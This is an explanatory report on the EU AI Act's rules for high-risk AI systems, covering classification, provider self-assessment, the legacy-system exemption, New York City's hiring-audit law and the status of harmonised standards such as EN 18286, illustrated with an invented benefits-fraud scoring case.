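# Continuing harms from high-risk AI systems in use: monitoring, standards, enforcement and remedies

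## What counts as a high-risk AI system, and why harm can continue after release

The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety part of a regulated product or serves a sensitive use such as hiring, credit or policing. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the Union amended it in July 2026. High-risk systems carry strict legal duties, most of which apply before release, when the company that builds the system must test it, document it and declare that it meets the requirements. Much of the harm comes later, once an employer, a bank or a public office starts using the system. Ways to deal with this harm include monitoring, repair, orders and fines from public authorities, and complaints and lawsuits from the people injured.

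In an invented example, a regional benefits office buys software that scores each housing-benefit claim for likely fraud. Claims with a high score go to an investigator, and payment stops until the investigation ends. The supplier trained the software on ten years of past investigations, which had focused most on people with several small employers, mostly cleaners, so the software flags cleaners. Each of them gets a letter and complains separately. The office answers each complaint on its own facts, sometimes with an apology, but nobody there counts how many come from cleaners. In the third year, a volunteer at an advice centre notices that 22 of the 40 files on her desk belong to people with more than one employer, and two other centres tell her they see the same pattern. By then the office has stopped payments to about a thousand people who had done nothing wrong. Real benefit scandals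 have followed a similar course on a far larger scale.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

The European Commission's *Article 6*, a page of its online edition of the EU AI Act, sets out two ways for a system to count as high-risk. One is based on Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

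The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's amending law of July 2026, narrowed this route. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as the Omnibus is formally known, a component counts as a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count unless its failure would be dangerous. The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as medical devices, but apply to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, only once the sector's own law includes matching rules. The Commission must write those rules for machinery so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

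The other route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A use that is not on the list is not high-risk by this route, however harmful it is, unless the Commission adds it. The Act provides for a review of the list every year. The benefits software falls under point 5(a), which covers systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. *Annex III*, an online copy of the list from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, gives the full text of this point.

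The office's software can be high-risk even though an investigator decides each claim. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) covers almost exactly this case, a tool that flags claims as possible fraud before a human case handler takes over. It classifies such a tool as high-risk because the flag determines who will face scrutiny, delay or suspension. Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's class, since human oversight is itself one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline for final guidelines.

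A provider may exempt its system from Annex III if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk because it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares material for someone else's assessment. One of the Commission's examples is a program that gathers attendance records into monthly reports without scoring anyone. The provider makes this judgement itself, but it must write down its reasoning and register the system, and an authority may ask to see the file. The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating things like their behaviour or economic situation, so the benefits software cannot use it.

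Both routes depend heavily on "intended purpose", the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Providers therefore have considerable influence over how their systems are classified. In the general principles part of its draft guidelines, the European Commission tries to limit this influence by treating a system as high-risk if the provider's marketing promotes high-risk uses, even if its terms of service exclude them.

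### Provider, deployer and affected person

The Act divides most of its duties between providers and deployers. Under the legal definitions reproduced by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than private use. In the invented case, the software company is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer.

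The cleaner is an affected person, meaning someone a system makes decisions about or can harm, and who is usually not its customer. The Austrian regulator RTR notes in its guide to the roles that affected persons appear in the Act but are not among its "actors". The cleaner did not choose the software, has no contract with its maker and may not know it exists. The company knows how the score works but not who received a letter. The office could find the pattern in its own files but has no particular reason to look for it.

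As the European Commission explains, a deployer becomes a provider, with all of a provider's duties, when it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that is high-risk.

### A model made for products

All this follows the pattern of EU product-safety law. Legislators set requirements for a type of product. Before sale, the manufacturer shows that its product meets them (the conformity assessment), in some cases with an outside examiner. It then puts the CE mark on the product, which allows it to be sold throughout the single market. After that, national market surveillance authorities check products on sale and can order a manufacturer to repair, withdraw or recall them. For AI, the requirements in the Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems* summary include risk management, the quality of training data, technical documentation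 and automatic logs. The Act also requires accuracy and human oversight.

A toaster suits this model well. Its dangers are few and physical, and a laboratory can reproduce them. Each toaster sold behaves like the one tested, whoever uses it. When it gives someone a shock, that person knows at once what happened and which product caused it.

The benefits software's error rate depends on whose claims it processes. Suppose an office receives 10,000 honest claims a year, 9,000 from people with one employer and 1,000 from people with several. The software wrongly flags 2% of the first group's claims (180) and 20% of the second group's (200), for an overall error rate of 3.8%. That might look tolerable in a test report. A second office then installs the same software, unchanged, in a city where 4,000 of the 10,000 honest claims come from people with several employers. At the same rates, the software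 wrongly flags 120 claims from people with one employer and 800 from people with several, so its overall error rate rises to 9.2%.

The harm a system does also depends on the people who operate it. If the system wrongly flags a payment, an investigator with time to read each file can clear the flag within a day. An investigator with sixty files a week leaves the payment frozen, and the same error does far more harm. The injured person also gets no obvious sign of what went wrong, such as an electric shock. The European Commission accepts that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a result, and therefore hard to tell whether it has treated a job applicant or a benefit claimant unfairly.

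The contrast with product law is slightly overstated, because product law has long covered medical devices that work better on some patients than on others. Like the rules for those devices, the Act requires providers to monitor their systems after release. But the heaviest duties still apply before sale, when nobody yet knows which offices will use the software or on whom.

### Four causes of continuing harm

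A measure that removes one cause of harm can leave another in place, so it matters why a system keeps hurting people. In the invented case, the harm could have four causes.

The bias against people with several employers was already in the training data when the system was released, and a careful assessment could have found it. Such a defect harms more people the longer the system runs, even if the defect itself gets no worse.

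Drift can occur without such a defect. It is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in the link between inputs and outcomes, that makes the outputs less reliable. Suppose that in the second year employers in the region move to a new payroll format, which reports some wages a month late. The software has not changed, but it treats the gaps as signs of hidden income, and wrong flags become more common among people with one employer too. The law calls for a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* defines as a change to the system after release that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. A change outside the system does not meet this definition, so monitoring has to catch the problem. Software that keeps learning after release does change, but those changes are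 not substantial modifications either if the provider planned and assessed them in advance.

A change of use can cause harm even if the system still performs its original task well. Suppose a manager starts using the score to pick old, closed claims from which to reclaim money. The supplier designed it for new claims with complete files, and on a five-year-old claim with half the documents missing, it is little better than a guess. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a system whose intended purpose changes counts as a new system and needs a new assessment, so the office might have become a provider without noticing. It is less clear whether using an unchanged score for a new decision "modifies" the system, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the article that governs these shifts of responsibility.

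Finally, a past decision can keep causing harm after the software is withdrawn. Suppose a benefits office switches off a tool that wrongly flagged a cleaner for fraud. She still owes €4,200 in supposedly overpaid benefit, plus interest. Her name is still on a list of suspected fraudsters, so another office rejects her application for childcare support. Even a recall, the most drastic measure in product law, would not help her. Someone has to review the files, cancel the debt, delete the entry and tell everyone who relied on it.

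### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, the core duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the Commission had proposed starting the duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were ready, subject to final deadlines. Parliament and Council rejected this and fixed the dates in the law.

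Many systems will stay outside the duties even then. Under Article 111(2), whose amended wording is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market or in service before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. (The Act's outright prohibitions apply regardless.) Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change significantly. That deadline covers the benefits software, but it falls nearly three years after the duties begin for new systems. A private employer's hiring tool or a bank's credit score has no such deadline.

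The exemption for systems already on the market also covers copies sold later, because it applies to a system's type and model rather than to each copy. If a company lawfully sells its first licence for a CV-screening tool in November 2027, it may sell the same tool to new employers in 2035 without any assessment, provided the design has not changed. The cut-off moved together with the start dates, so Annex III systems have sixteen more months to qualify for the exemption than under the original text.

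The European Commission's *Recital 177* gives three reasons for treating existing systems differently: legal certainty, time to adapt, and continuity for the people and bodies that rely on them. These reasons have some merit. Several requirements concern how developers built a system, and a provider may be unable to reconstruct how a team that has since left chose its training data. An office that had to switch off its software overnight might also make payments late. Data-protection and equality law still apply to existing systems in the meantime.

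The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *The AI Act*, written before the Omnibus, calls the rule a loophole. Product-safety laws usually give old goods a later but definite deadline, after which non-compliant ones must leave the market. The Act sets a similar deadline for general-purpose AI models, the large models on which others build. Those on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The firm also says older products might gain an unfair advantage. It concedes that rapid technical progress may push many old systems out of use anyway, but doubts that this will happen to tools with one specific job.

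The objection seems stronger. Adaptation and continuity are good reasons for a transition period, even a long one, but not for one that never ends. Legislators found an end date workable for public authorities, and it is hard to see why a bank would need longer than a benefits office.

Whether an old system stays exempt now depends largely on what counts as a significant change. Recital 177 equates this with a substantial modification and mentions changes in "design or intended purpose", but the article and the explanation in the Omnibus mention only design. If an employer starts using an old hiring tool to choose whom to dismiss, the Act could therefore apply under the recital's wording but not under the article's, and recitals do not bind a court. Drift does not alter the design, so an old system can perform worse for years without losing its exemption. A thorough repair may well alter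 the design and make every duty apply at once. In *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems*, the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte tells companies to document a system's design before the cut-off date and to control changes carefully after it. That is sound advice under the current rule, but it gives a company with a faulty tool a reason to repair as little as possible.

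## How providers assess their own systems

Most high-risk AI systems can be released without anyone outside the company having to examine them. The provider decides whether the duties apply, judges how much risk is acceptable, checks its own documents and signs a declaration that the system complies. In the invented example, the supplier of the benefits software could put the CE mark on its product without a public authority or laboratory reviewing any of its documents.

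### Deciding whether the duties apply

The provider starts by comparing its system's intended purpose with Annex III, the list of sensitive uses. If it concludes that the purpose is not on the list, it does not have to document that conclusion or register the system. If the purpose is on the list, the provider can still claim the Article 6(3) exemption, for instance for preparatory work. It must then record its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

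The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have abolished this registration. Parliament and Council kept it but shortened the form. Under the final text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the provider no longer has to enter a summary of its reasons or the countries where it offers the system, but it must still enter its name, the system's name and purpose, and the ground for the exemption. A trade union that searches the database for hiring tools may therefore learn that a company regards its CV software as a narrow procedural tool, but not why. The shorter form seems to save little, since the company must write down its reasons anyway.

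Higher risk classes carry more duties, so providers have an incentive to classify their systems lower. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) warns of "risk hacking", in which providers use their control over how risk is measured to get their systems into too low a class. A supplier might rename its score for job applicants a "suggested reading order" and describe it as preparation for a recruiter's decision. The exemption for preparatory tasks would still not apply, because scoring applicants on their personal characteristics is profiling, which rules it out. A market surveillance authority can overrule the provider's classification, but it first needs a reason to examine the system.

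### Risk management and the risk that remains

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use. The provider lists the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimates their size under both intended use and foreseeable misuse. After release, it adds any risks found in the monitoring data. It must first remove or reduce each risk through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for what design cannot remove, and then give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must also test the system against measures and thresholds that it set beforehand.

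The supplier of the benefits software might retrain it on a fairer sample of past claims, block any flag that rests mainly on the number of employers, and warn offices in the manual about late wage reports. Article 9(3) limits the assessment to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. An office that gives each investigator sixty files a week creates a serious risk, but the supplier can do little about it beyond adding a warning to the manual.

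Residual risk is the risk that remains after these measures. Article 9(5) requires it to be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, but gives no figure. Under internal control, the provider decides whether it is acceptable. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity but, as Gasiola and colleagues point out, the Commission has never proposed a specific method for calculating risk.

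Even the probability can be stated in several correct ways, and a supplier that wants its risk to look acceptable will put the lowest figure in the file. In the first benefits office of the earlier example, the probability that an honest claim is wrongly flagged is 3.8% (380 in 10,000), but for people with several employers it is 20%. If such a person claims once a year for five years, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

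A provider also has discretion in how it combines probability with severity. Suppose a wrong flag usually delays a payment by three weeks, which the supplier rates 2 on a scale of 10, but one wrong flag in fifty leads to an eviction, which it rates 9. The average severity is 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 9, or 2.14, which is barely above the rating for a delay even though seven or eight families a year lose their homes. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, which would presumably start with the evictions. That seems the better reading of a law meant to protect fundamental rights, but it does not bind any provider. A European standard on AI risk management may eventually narrow this discretion. Trade unions describe the draft in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) as covering fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

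### Internal control and outside examiners

The next step is the conformity assessment. Under internal control, the procedure in Annex VI, the provider verifies that its quality management system (its written procedures for design, testing, data and so on) complies with the Act. It examines its technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements, and checks that the design process and the plan for post-market monitoring match that documentation. The Omnibus changed the rules so that companies with fewer than 750 employees can generally use a simplified form for the documentation.

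The provider then signs the EU declaration of conformity, in which it declares on its sole responsibility that the system complies. It keeps the declaration and the documentation for ten years in case an authority asks for them. It adds the CE mark, in digital form if it supplies the system digitally, and in most cases registers an Annex III system in the EU database. A notified body's identification number follows the mark only if that body took part in the assessment, so the mark on a self-assessed system has no number.

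Whether a notified body must take part depends on the type of system:

| System | Who assesses it before release |
|---|---|
| Annex III areas 2 to 8, such as hiring, credit and benefits | The provider alone |
| Biometric systems (remote identification, categorisation, emotion recognition) whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider alone or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
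| The same biometric systems without such standards or specifications, or with only partial use of them | A notified body |
| Products whose own safety law always requires an outside examiner, such as medical devices above the lowest risk class | A notified body, which checks the AI requirements along with the rest |
| Products whose safety law accepts harmonised standards instead of an outside examiner, such as many toys | The manufacturer alone, if it has applied standards or specifications covering all the AI requirements as well as the standards for the product |

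The last row looks odd, because AI in a product only counts as high-risk if the product's own law requires an outside assessment. The Omnibus explains that being classified as high-risk does not remove a choice the manufacturer already had under that law. If the law lets a toy maker rely on standards instead of an outside assessment, the toy maker can still do so after adding AI to the toy.

Assessment by a notified body involves much more scrutiny than a self-declaration. Under Annex VII, the procedure for biometric systems, the body examines the quality management system and technical documentation, and it can inspect the training and test data. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it runs its own, and as a last resort it can demand access to the trained model. It also carries out periodic audits and assesses later changes that could affect compliance. Its certificate for an Annex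 III system lasts at most four years and requires a fresh assessment to renew, whereas a self-declaration does not expire.

Outside assessment works differently in two cases. If a police, immigration or asylum authority will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The Omnibus also makes the AI Office responsible for any outside assessment of some systems it supervises directly, including many that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The Commission then delegates the assessment to a notified body.

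### What the deployer's assessment adds

A provider assesses its system for all buyers at once and may know little about any of them. Article 27 therefore requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use an Annex III system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, or private employers that use hiring tools unless they provide public services.

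The deployer describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups the system is likely to affect, and what harm they might suffer. It also says who will oversee the system and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The benefits office would have had to write down, before the first letter went out, that the software might stop honest people's payments and that cleaners with several jobs might be among them. It could then have planned to count complaints by type of claimant, though it could also have written only vaguely about "vulnerable groups".

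On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for these assessments. The AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, according to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. An explanatory notice covers who must do the assessment, when, and how it relates to the provider's duties. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office has invited deployers to test the draft on their own systems. Once the questionnaire is final, deployers must use it and send the results to the market surveillance authority. The duty starts on 2 December 2027, and deployers must update the assessment if it goes out of date.

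This is still self-assessment, usually by an organisation that has already decided to buy the system. The deployer must notify the authority but does not need its approval, and Article 27 does not require the deployer to consult affected people. Public authorities must, however, enter a summary of the findings in the EU database. The Omnibus also lets deployers reuse parts of the impact assessment that data-protection law may already require. This avoids duplicate work where the questions are the same, but a rushed deployer could fill the form with text it wrote mainly about handling personal data.

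### When a changed system needs a new assessment

A substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change after release that affects compliance or the intended purpose, requires a new conformity assessment. This is manageable for ordinary machines such as lifts, which manufacturers rarely rebuild, but AI providers may update their systems every week.

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes a hospital that uses software to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. Twelve institutions in the country hold licences for the software. An outbreak of respiratory disease affects older patients most, and the new cases do not resemble the training data. The provider retrains the model in overnight updates for about a month, adds fairness constraints to reduce differences between age groups, and changes how the system explains its results. The hospital's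 own engineers make further changes that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists the system is still the same, but many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment.

It is hard to say who is right under the Act. The provider may have planned for retraining, but probably not for new fairness constraints. It can only find out whether those constraints affect compliance by testing, so it has to do part of an assessment to learn whether it needs one. Small changes can also add up. If fifteen monthly updates each raise the benefits software's wrong-flag rate by 0.2 percentage points, the rate goes from 3.8% to 6.8%, though no single update may have looked substantial to the supplier.

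If the hospital changes the system substantially enough to become its provider, the Omnibus requires the original company to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give access for testing.

Ferrario proposes to treat a system as the same only while it keeps the same function, the same requirements for working properly, and the same level of performance against them. By that test the hospital has a new system, unless the provider's documents already allowed for the changes. The test is clearer than the legal definition but may be too strict, because drift alone can lower performance, so a system that nobody had changed could count as new. His practical recommendations do not depend on the philosophy. He says providers should state the intended purpose in testable terms and report performance in a standard format, so that others can compare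 versions and copies.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, handles device updates through predetermined change control plans. Congress gave it explicit authority for these in December 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan with its device application. In the plan, the manufacturer describes each intended change, explains how it will collect data, retrain, test and release the new version, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

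For instance, a company whose software detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new makes of scanner. The plan could allow the company to release a new version only if that version finds at least 92% of strokes in a test set the developers have never seen and raises no more false alarms than the old version.

The AI Act's exception for changes planned in advance is similar. The technical documentation must describe such changes in detail and explain how the system will stay compliant. The main difference is that FDA staff review the American plan before the manufacturer relies on it, whereas under internal control the provider approves its own plan. No one else has to check whether a description such as "quarterly retraining on current data" is detailed enough.

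### New York City's hiring law

New York City provides the best evidence of what happens when companies decide for themselves whether a law applies. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. They must have an independent auditor check each tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on their website and notify applicants.

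The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The city's law sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

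The law is in one way stricter than the EU's internal control, because an outsider does the audit. But employers have wide leeway in deciding whether they need an audit. The law only covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The law can therefore apply to one employer but not to another that uses identical software.

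For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents in the law's first months. Among 391 employers, they found 18 that had posted audit reports (5%) and 13 that had posted notices (3%). They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, a situation they call "null compliance". An employer with nothing on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was out of scope, or might have paid for an audit and kept the results private.

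These figures date from when auditing hiring tools was a new business, but a longer search produced broadly similar results. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applications. Comparing the two percentages exaggerates the gap, because plenty of that software is not covered by the law, but the gap is still very large.

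The published results also looked suspiciously good. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had good reason not to publish them, because a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more than the fine for not publishing. That fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation.

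Missing data can also make the results look better than they are. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, a ratio of 0.84, but another 60 applicants are left out of the calculation because they did not state their sex. If those 60 were 20 men, 10 of whom advanced, and 40 women, none of whom did, the true rates are 50% and 30%, and the ratio falls to 0.6. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for such missing data, they found that the tools could often be breaching the four-fifths rule.

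In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the city's AI hiring law in its first two years. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed bias audits posted by 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

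The 17 violations are only potential, and several may belong to one company, so fewer than 17 of the 32 companies may have broken the law. Timko and Schmidt, whose consulting firm sells such audits, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. However, the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so the review could not determine how many of the far larger group that had not published one should have done so.

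DLA Piper reports that when the comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was advised to complain to the employer in question. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

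The department blamed limited resources and agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that it would not study why so few people complain, set up a process to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, or fully investigate the potential violations that the comptroller had found. Under a new commissioner, the department has since become more aggressive in its general enforcement and gained funding and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). This is not yet evidence that it checks hiring tools any better.

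### Expertise against conflict of interest

There is a serious case for self-assessment, because the provider knows its system better than anyone else and can test every update as it is made. Wright and colleagues note that in New York, employers and their auditors typically lacked access to the vendor's training data and the inner workings of the tool, so the independent auditors knew less about the tool than the vendor did.

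Qualified examiners are also scarce. Recital 125 of the AI Act limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase", partly because of the current experience of professional certifiers. As a stopgap, the Omnibus lets notified bodies from fields such as medical devices assess AI under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If every hiring tool and credit-scoring system needed a certificate, providers would probably face a long queue, and the fees would be hardest on small companies.

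Outside examiners have conflicts of interest too, because the manufacturer pays them. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of the French company PIP, which was filling breast implants with industrial silicone.

The objection to self-assessment is that a provider which finds its own residual risk unacceptable has to pay for a redesign and a delay, while the harm from wrongly finding it acceptable falls mainly on other people. An open letter to EU leaders makes a related argument about large general-purpose models. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the letter demands that the EU build the capacity to verify providers' claims, because the strictest duties rest on self-declarations.

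The evidence does not show that self-assessed systems are more harmful than certified ones, and nobody has been able to compare the two under the AI Act because its duties have not started. New York's experience mostly concerns letting employers decide for themselves whether the rules apply, which worked fairly badly. Employers did not have to explain their decisions, so researchers could not tell compliance from evasion. When the city reviewed documents, it missed most of what the comptroller's staff found.

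The AI Act does better in one respect, since a provider that uses the Article 6(3) exemption must register and document its reasons. But a provider that decides its system was never on the Annex III list leaves no more of a record than a New York employer that discloses nothing. Requiring providers to write a short record in doubtful cases would add little work and close much of this gap.

Self-assessment seems defensible for the technical work, provided that a competent authority later reviews a fair number of the files. It is much harder to defend for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The supplier of the benefits software may know better than anyone how often the software wrongly stops a payment, but that gives the supplier no special authority to decide how many such errors are acceptable. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the other Annex III areas without a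 new law, but it must first consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the assessments.

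## Technical standards and the presumption of conformity

The AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and an acceptable residual risk, but gives no figure for either. The EU leaves such detail to harmonised standards, which are technical standards written by private European bodies at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gains the presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat its system as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show that it does not. The people who write the standards therefore have a lot of influence over what the law requires in practice.

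### How a harmonised standard comes about

The European Commission begins with a standardisation request, which lists the legal requirements that the standards should cover. For the AI Act, it sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies that work together as CEN-CENELEC. The request covers ten subjects, including risk management, dataset quality, logging, human oversight and accuracy.

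A joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Its experts come from companies, universities and civil society, and they apply through their national standards body, such as DIN in Germany. Commission officials observe meetings but do not draft. About 200 people registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, according to CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). The workload is heavy enough that the committee has issued a paper with tips on managing stress, which CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025) mentions among its "good practices".

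A finished draft goes to public enquiry. The national standards bodies of 34 countries collect comments and vote on the draft, the committee revises it, and the national bodies normally vote again. After the standard is published, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, and the presumption of conformity applies only once this reference is published.

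### What citation gives a provider

The presumption mainly benefits suppliers by shifting the burden of proof to the authority. Suppose a cited standard required the supplier of the benefits software to test it on at least 1,000 honest claims from each main group of claimants. If the supplier did so, an authority could not object merely because it would have preferred 5,000. It would have to show that the software breaches the Act despite the tests. A supplier that had used its own method would have to justify that method.

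The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, and only if the provider follows the standard. The provider must still carry out the conformity assessment and sign the declaration, but it does not need to buy a certificate. Providers of most Annex III systems assess conformity themselves, so Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) are wrong to state in *EN 18286*, a July 2026 presentation by the certification company BSI, that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment.

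### The first cited standard

EN 18286, on quality management, is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October. Its scope is fairly modest, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything." The standard adds detail to Article 17, which requires a quality management system that also covers problems after release.

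CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces part of the October 2025 draft, which has separate clauses on post-market monitoring, serious incidents, changes to a system and failures to meet requirements. The draft defines monitoring as repeatedly determining a system's status, so a single check after launch would not be enough.

It also defines a complaint broadly, as a statement that an AI system breaks the rules or "has caused or is causing harm". The complainant does not have to be a customer, so a letter from a cleaner whose benefit has stopped would count. But the cleaner would normally write to the benefits office, and the supplier can act on her complaint only if the office passes it on.

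The draft defines corrective action as removing the cause of a failure and preventing it from happening again, whereas in the Act the term usually means bringing a faulty system into compliance, disabling it, withdrawing it from sale or recalling it. Under the draft's definition, clearing one cleaner's file would not be enough. The supplier would have to find out why the software flags people with several employers and change whatever is responsible. Neither definition requires anyone to repay the benefits those people have already lost.

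Naderi and colleagues point out that EN 18286 also gives "quality" an unusual meaning. In the general vocabulary of quality management, a product has quality if it meets the requirements of customers and other interested parties, but in EN 18286 it must meet the legal requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. A benefits office might be happy with software that saves it money, but the supplier could not treat that satisfaction as proof of quality.

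An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, but the European Commission considered its goals and definitions too different from the Act's. ISO/IEC 42001 mainly concerns whether an organisation governs AI responsibly, whereas EN 18286 concerns whether each of a provider's systems complies with the law. Naderi and colleagues also find nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 that matches the Act's duty to report serious incidents.

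EN 18286 does not cover most of the technical requirements. It does not provide a risk-management method, a test for the quality of training data or a minimum accuracy. A supplier could follow all its procedures for measuring errors and still sell software that wrongly flags one in five cleaners. The draft's advice on consulting affected people about their rights is in an "informative" annex, so following it is optional. The standard does not cover the duties of deployers.

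There is also some doubt about whether the presumption covers the quality management obligations in Article 17. Article 40(1) of the Act grants the presumption for the requirements in one section, on matters such as risk management and accuracy, but Article 17 is in the next section. The European Commission's standardisation request likewise mentions a presumption only for Articles 9 to 15. But the Omnibus refers to a presumption for the obligations in both sections, so lawmakers evidently expect it to cover quality management too, although a court could still read Article 40(1) more narrowly.

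### The drafts that are still missing

The other main standards remain drafts, which the prefix "pr" indicates:

| Standard | Subject | Article of the Act | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | German public enquiry closed on 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Data governance | 10 | Still a draft in July 2026 |
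| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | New draft in mid-2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Still a draft in July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Still a draft in July 2026 |

The logging standard was originally meant to cover transparency and human oversight too. Only logging appears in the title of the mid-2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), so the committee seems to have moved the other two subjects elsewhere.

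The Commission's first request, in 2023, set a deadline of April 2025 for the standards. That month the committee still expected to send its drafts out for comment over the summer, but EN 18286 did not go out until the autumn. At the Copenhagen meeting, the Commission pressed for the "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

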